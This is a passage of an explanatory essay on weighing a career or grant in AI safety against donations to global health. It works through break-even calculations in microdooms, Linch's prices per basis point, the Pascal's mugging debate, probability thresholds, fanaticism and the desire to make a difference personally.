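Others argue that if our intuitions are even slightly better than chance, the funder should follow them even when the evidence is poor. DiGiovanni doubts that we have direct evidence that intuitions are this reliable on questions about the whole future, and thinks they may reflect biases in which possibilities people have noticed. He also does not accept that the unknown effects cancel out, because not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance, and because each newly discovered effect should change our expectations about the rest.

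The researcher Richard Ngo raises the problem of where cluelessness ends. We also use crude models and overlook possibilities in everyday decisions, but nobody concludes that we are clueless about what to have for dinner. DiGiovanni's test for cluelessness is whether the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply from August 2026, objects that it is unclear when we should stop trusting a best guess and suspend judgment instead.

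For the funder, the dispute is about whether the set of reasonable probabilities includes any value of q below 0.5. If the range were 0.52 to 0.7, the project would avert between 2 and 20 microdooms and would be better than doing nothing by DiGiovanni's own rule. He acknowledges that intuitions about this differ, partly because people infer different things from past discoveries that well-meant work could backfire. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (*Announcing*, 2026) invited essays in reply to him and offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique.

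Bracketing is one proposed way to act despite cluelessness. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) describes a version in which we set aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, then add up the effects on the people who remain. A treatment that cures a child of parasitic worms clearly helps that child, so this counts in favour of the treatment even if we cannot tell how it will affect people in a thousand years. DiGiovanni notes that people who accept this reasoning should arguably prioritise problems with near-term effects. Bracketing would support AI safety work only to the extent that we can identify people whom the work makes better off.

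## Which decisions need an absolute number

Someone can be confident that AI safety work does more good than harm and still have little idea how much good it does. For some decisions this doesn't matter. Suppose two safety organisations offer a researcher jobs at the same salary, and she thinks the first job would avert three times as many microdooms as the second. She should take the first job whether the figures are 30 and 10 or 0.3 and 0.1. She needs only the ratio and confidence that both jobs lower the risk.

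The ratio is no longer enough if the jobs also differ in some other way. Say the first job pays $30,000 a year less, and she would have given the extra money to the Against Malaria Foundation. If it costs about $4,000 to save a life, her donations would have saved about 7.5 lives a year. She has to decide whether the additional risk reduction is worth more than those lives, which depends on how many more microdooms the first job averts.

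| Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Whether to go ahead with a project that costs almost nothing | Whether it helps or harms |
| Which of two similar safety jobs to take | The ratio, and confidence that both help |
| Which of two equally expensive applicants to fund | The ratio, and confidence that both help |
| Whether to accept lower pay to work on safety | The absolute size, or a bound on it |
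| Whether to work on AI safety or donate to global health | The absolute size, or a bound on it |
| How much a government should spend on reducing the risk | The absolute size, or a bound on it |

Sempere makes a similar distinction in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, where he reserves quick ratios for minor decisions. He also reports Ozzie Gooen's argument for ratios, that they may still hold when people's values change. If a funder decides that the future is much larger than expected, every absolute value changes, but the ratios between similar grants may stay roughly the same.

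### The break-even method

Choosing between AI safety and global health rarely requires an exact figure. It is usually enough to know whether the person's contribution is above or below the break-even point, where both options do the same amount of good.

About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the probability of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 present lives in expectation. Suppose someone could work on AI safety or take another career and donate $10,000 a year for 40 years. At $4,000 per life, the donations would save 100 lives. The break-even point is:

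100 / 8,000 = 0.0125 microdooms

This break-even point equals a 1 in 80 million chance of preventing extinction, or 0.0125 microdooms. If the person estimates their contribution at 0.3 to 300 microdooms, even the bottom of the range is 24 times the break-even point, so their uncertainty by a factor of 1,000 doesn't affect the choice.

A range from 0.001 to 1 microdoom is just as wide but does not settle the choice. If this is a 90% interval and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the career has about a one in three chance of doing less good than the donations would. Its average effect is still 0.29 microdooms, so someone who wants to save the most lives in expectation should choose AI safety. They also have a good reason to investigate further before committing 40 years to it.

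Of the 2023 and 2026 estimates compared earlier, only the lowest, 0.01 microdooms, is below the break-even point of 0.0125. A p(doom) can sometimes settle the question too, because it caps the risk a person could remove. To break even, a person has to remove one part in 300,000 of the risk if it is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, but more than a third of it if it is 1 in 30 million.

The figure of 8,000 lives depends on some simplifications. A child saved from malaria usually has more years left than the average person alive today, which raises the break-even point somewhat. So does counting catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship, because averting one may save no lives. Counting people not yet born lowers the break-even point, possibly by many orders of magnitude.

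*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) compares a $10,000 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation with the same donation to AI safety, and asks how many future people there must be for AI safety to save more lives. According to a summary of the paper, the malaria donation saves 2.5 lives. Kosonen assumes that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, a deliberately cautious figure based on cutting a 0.1% risk by 1%. At that rate, $10,000 averts 0.0001 microdooms (a 1 in 10 billion chance of extinction), which saves 0.8 lives in expectation if only people alive today count. The AI safety donation saves more than the malaria donation if more than 25 billion lives are at stake. Kosonen calculates that this requires humanity to last only 265 years with a population of 11 billion.

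### How an estimate can end up on the wrong side

An interval that assumes independent errors may be too narrow. For example, an estimate might have a midpoint of 1 microdoom and five factors, each uncertain by a factor of ten. The bottom of its interval is about 0.08 microdooms if the errors are independent, which is well above the break-even point, but 0.003 if they are perfectly correlated, which is below it. Separate estimates can also share an error. All the published ones assume that safety research lowers the risk, and most depend on a guess about how much, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

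Whether a career raises or lowers the risk also matters. If a career will change the risk by 10 microdooms, up or down, it breaks even with the donations when the chance that it lowers the risk is about 50.06%. Although this threshold seems very low, DiGiovanni would deny that anyone is entitled to say the chance is above 50%.

Karnofsky's adjustment towards a prior can also reverse the choice, but only if the prior is centred below the break-even point. Suppose someone calculates 10 microdooms with an interval spanning three orders of magnitude, while their prior is centred on 0.001 microdooms and spans one order of magnitude. The calculation then gets a weight of one tenth, and the adjusted midpoint is 0.0025 microdooms, which makes the donations the better choice. If the prior were centred exactly on the break-even point, the adjusted midpoint would be 0.024 microdooms and AI safety would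 still be the better choice. Two people who accept the same calculation can therefore disagree about the choice because their priors differ.

### A funder's threshold

A funder can use a price per basis point in the same way. Linch discussed paying $100 million to $1 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points (one basis point), which is $125 to $1,250 per present life. If the alternative is saving lives at $4,000 each, a funder who counts only present people should be willing to pay up to $3.2 billion per basis point. Linch's prices are lower because money is limited. A funder who can buy a basis point for $100 million elsewhere should not pay $3 billion for one, even if it is worth that much.

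Linch's prices also varied by kind of grant. At about $300 million per basis point, Linch leaned towards funding urgent grants but wanted more research before funding those that could wait. At $1 billion, Linch would still have supported research and seed funding, partly because more money might arrive later. At well over $10 billion, Linch opposed funding the work and mostly opposed studying it in depth.

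Linch started with a project that people had once rejected but had recently come to consider worth funding. Linch worked out the price this implied for reducing the risk, then raised it by assuming that the project removed less risk than Linch believed and that funders would have more money in future. A friend divided all the available money by the remaining risk, allowed for diminishing returns, and got slightly lower figures. So the prices largely reflect how much money funders have and what they already consider worth funding. In 2022 Linch saw more reasons to raise the prices than to lower them, but also thought that overspending does more damage than underspending.

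A threshold like this can rule out a whole field. If the chance of extinction from an asteroid this century is one in a million, as Toby Ord estimates, eliminating it is worth only $1 million at the lower price. A cheap project could still qualify. Linch's example costs $100,000 and removes a tenth of the asteroid risk, so it costs exactly $1 million per microdoom.

Sempere applied the prices to GovAI and concluded that it looked like an outstanding opportunity. His conclusion holds after correcting his arithmetic. At $100 million per basis point, the corrected average of 5.2 basis points is worth $520 million, and even the bottom of the range, 0.06 basis points, is worth $6 million. The grant was about $430,000, although it paid for only part of GovAI's work. A funder could therefore approve the grant even though the range spans a factor of more than 300, provided that GovAI does no harm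 and the guesses are not consistently too high. If more projects pass this test than the funder can afford, the funder has to rank them, which requires only ratios.

### Is AI safety a Pascal's mugging?

Someone who accepts the break-even calculation may still hesitate to spend a career on a 1 in 80 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Some people call AI safety a Pascal's mugging for this reason. In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that it isn't one, because your chance of averting the catastrophe yourself is high enough. He also rejected the reply that AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom) is high, since the relevant probability is your own chance of averting the catastrophe.

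In Thornley's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one in a "bajillion" chance that he is telling the truth, but he points out that the fate of 10 bajillion people is at stake. When you object that this is a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, since the chance of hell is 50%. His reply would not persuade anyone to hand over a wallet, because a 50% chance of hell is no evidence that he can affect the coin.

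Thornley thinks the chance is high enough for AI because the outcome is still open and most readers are at most about four steps from presidents and the heads of AI companies. They can influence someone who influences someone else, and so on. This shows that a route exists, but not how likely it is to succeed. Suppose there are four steps, and the person at the end could certainly prevent a catastrophe. If each step succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of success is 100 in a million. If each succeeds 1% of the time, it is 0.01 in a million, just below the break-even point. The phrase "way higher than 1 in a bajillion" is compatible with either figure, and one commenter asked Thornley for an estimate.

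Another commenter thought that Thornley had misread the people who appeal to a high p(doom). In the commenter's view, they are usually discussing what society or the US government should do, and they assume that governments could greatly reduce the risk, which makes a high p(doom) a sufficient answer. Thornley accepted this for governments but had mostly seen the argument used to reassure individuals. For an individual, the argument also needs the premise that a high p(doom) gives that person a high chance of averting doom, which Thornley considers too doubtful to leave unstated.

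Others objected that the stranger can only help or do nothing, whereas people in AI safety might also cause a catastrophe. Thornley agreed that the chance of causing one also has to count, which makes D the quantity that matters.

### Risks of one in a million

Gregory Lewis argued in 2022 that people routinely act on probabilities as low as one in a million without being accused of falling for Pascal's mugging. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis puts the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash at no more than one per million flights. Pilots still practise for engine failures in simulators and plan for one in a briefing before every take-off. Skipping one briefing would raise the risk by even less than one in a million, but most people admire pilots who never skip it. Astronomers also look for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, although Lewis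 puts the chance of a collision at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

Lewis chose one in a million as a deliberately cautious threshold and accepted that something different might apply at a probability like 10⁻⁶⁰. Jurkovic's estimate of 31 microdooms is well above that threshold, while Hazem's corrected estimate of 0.6 microdooms is slightly below it.

A fixed probability cutoff is awkward, however, because people can divide the same risk in different ways. Lewis estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who did it once a day for 60 years would have roughly a one in six chance of being injured. Anyone who ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 would ignore the risk of each crossing but take the 60-year risk seriously.

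A career demands much more of a person than a pilot's precautions do. A commenter on Thornley's argument asked how large the probability has to be to justify a whole career rather than a small precaution like wearing a seatbelt. We can answer this with the break-even method, which includes what the person gives up. Some people do spend whole careers on remote risks, such as the investigators who study near misses to make air accidents even rarer, and Lewis considers such careers worthwhile.

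A reader of Lewis's essay proposed a different test, which judges a tiny probability by the evidence behind it. A one in a trillion chance calculated from good data on asteroids is acceptable, but a figure that someone has more or less made up is suspect because it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. AI safety does much worse on this test than aviation. Lewis shared the intuition but preferred to handle weak evidence with a sceptical prior, which lowers the estimate instead of ruling it out.

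### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers would treat any probability below a certain threshold as zero. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues for doing so however much is at stake, because people who always maximise expected value will sometimes accept a series of bets that almost certainly leaves them destitute.

In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen lists some suggested limits below which a probability can be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. The table applies each limit to two estimates of one person's contribution, assuming that the person cannot do harm.

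| Limit | In microdooms | Contribution of 31 microdooms | Contribution of 0.6 microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Ignore | Ignore |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 6.9 | Count | Ignore |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 0.0000000005 | Count | Count |

So the choice of limit can decide whether a safety career has any value. Monton considers the limit subjective within reason.

Even Monton's limit would not stop every mugger. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. The stranger claims that the brewery also makes vaccines and needs £2 for electricity to stop a plague that would kill everyone. The descendant gives the story a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, which is twice Monton's limit. Since 10 quadrillion people might live in the future, buying the pint saves an expected ten lives. The descendant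 objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, but this only reduces the benefit to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days. (Balfour's mugger says 200, an arithmetic slip.) The mugger then points out that every choice, even which shop to visit, might very slightly affect the chance of extinction.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defends the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, however small, there is some prize large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the guaranteed benefit. In the paper's main example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives.

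Wilkinson grants that choosing the research feels absurd, but doubts that our feelings about small probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences. In one argument, people can trade a guaranteed benefit for a 99% chance of a vastly larger one, and most would accept. If they keep accepting similar trades, each with 99% of the previous probability, the probability falls below one in a million after about 1,400 trades. To avoid fanaticism, they must refuse one of these trades or give up ranking the options consistently.

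According to a summary of Tarsney's work, a person's preferences can be incomplete and therefore neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism.

Most of this dispute is about probabilities far smaller than the usual estimates for AI safety. A career that averts 10 microdooms saves 80,000 people alive today in expectation, without counting quadrillions of future people.

### Other people's choices

Kosonen examines three objections to prioritising the far future and considers the strongest to be that one person probably makes no difference. Either a catastrophe happens whatever you do, humanity survives whatever you do, or, in rare cases, your action decides the outcome. According to this objection, you should ignore the third possibility if it is improbable enough.

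In her reply, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a million defence systems each have a 1 in 200,000 chance of stopping it. If every operator launches, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one system succeeds. But operators who use Condorcet's limit will each ignore their own system's chance, so if launching has any drawback, nobody will launch. A rule that avoids this result has to take into account what everyone could do together. By that standard, the effective altruism movement has more than a negligible chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, so the objection fails.

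One reader of the summary objected that an operator can choose only whether to launch one system, so a probability that depends on a million other people's choices shouldn't affect the decision. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences should compare how each available option changes the outcome. The reader may be right, but an operator who reasons this way and also counts small probabilities will still launch if the cost is low enough. The asteroid case is therefore a problem for ignoring small probabilities rather than for judging one's own effect.

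### Wanting to make the difference oneself

Someone may accept that a safety career has a higher expected value and still prefer to save lives from malaria, because they don't want to risk achieving nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that this preference is hard to reconcile with benevolence, the wish for the world to be better. Their example is Evie, who has $1,000 to donate. She believes that reducing extinction risk has the higher expected value, but also that donating to it will almost certainly change nothing.

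If Evie donates to global health because she is averse to risk, she avoids only the risk that her own money is wasted, and the world remains just as exposed to extinction. If she were averse to risk in how well the whole world does, that might be a reason to reduce the chance of extinction, although Greaves and colleagues note that it can also be a reason not to.

A coin toss shows how the two kinds of risk differ. The entries below, adapted from an example in the paper, show how good the world will be.

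| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 22 |

Option A makes a difference of exactly 10 whether a coin lands heads or tails. Option B makes no difference on heads and a difference of 22 on tails, so someone who is afraid of achieving nothing may prefer A. But if we include what would have happened anyway, the world gets an even chance of 10 or 20 under A and an even chance of 10 or 22 under B, so B is at least as good for the world by any measure.

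The same aversion can make a group do worse for certain. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm, say the equivalent of 0.2 lives. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one succeeds. Two safe projects do 3.6 lives' worth of good, while two risky ones are certain to save four lives. But if Rio and Renzo each want to be fairly sure of saving someone themselves, they will both choose the safe project. Two AI safety researchers could face the same choice if one's method works only on AI systems like today's and the other's only on very different ones.

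None of this is an argument against calculating D. Greaves and colleagues accept that someone who maximises the expected difference they make will choose the same actions as someone who maximises the expected value of the world. The problem is wanting a large D for its own sake. In one of the paper's examples, Jon hopes that a landslide was severe because he could then rescue six people instead of two, although 14 would die instead of one. Similarly, a safety researcher could contribute more microdooms if the starting risk were higher, but shouldn't hope that it is.

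Perhaps people like Evie want a meaningful life, and a donor who has prevented hundreds of children from dying of malaria can point to that achievement. Greaves and colleagues find this motive understandable but doubt it is coherent if the meaning is supposed to come from benevolence. Someone who cares about personal achievement for other reasons can consistently prefer the malaria donation, as long as they don't claim it does more good.

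People who dislike long odds could instead judge the difference their group makes. If 1,100 people together lower the risk by one percentage point, the group's effect is 1 in 100, which is above even Buffon's limit. Rio and Renzo would also choose the better pair of projects if they were averse only to the risk that both of them fail. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only those two people and not everyone. They suspect that once it includes everyone, the concern with making a difference turns back into ordinary concern for the world.

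You also can't decide whether one more person should join a field by judging the field as a whole, because a newcomer who is fully replaceable adds nothing, however successful the field is.
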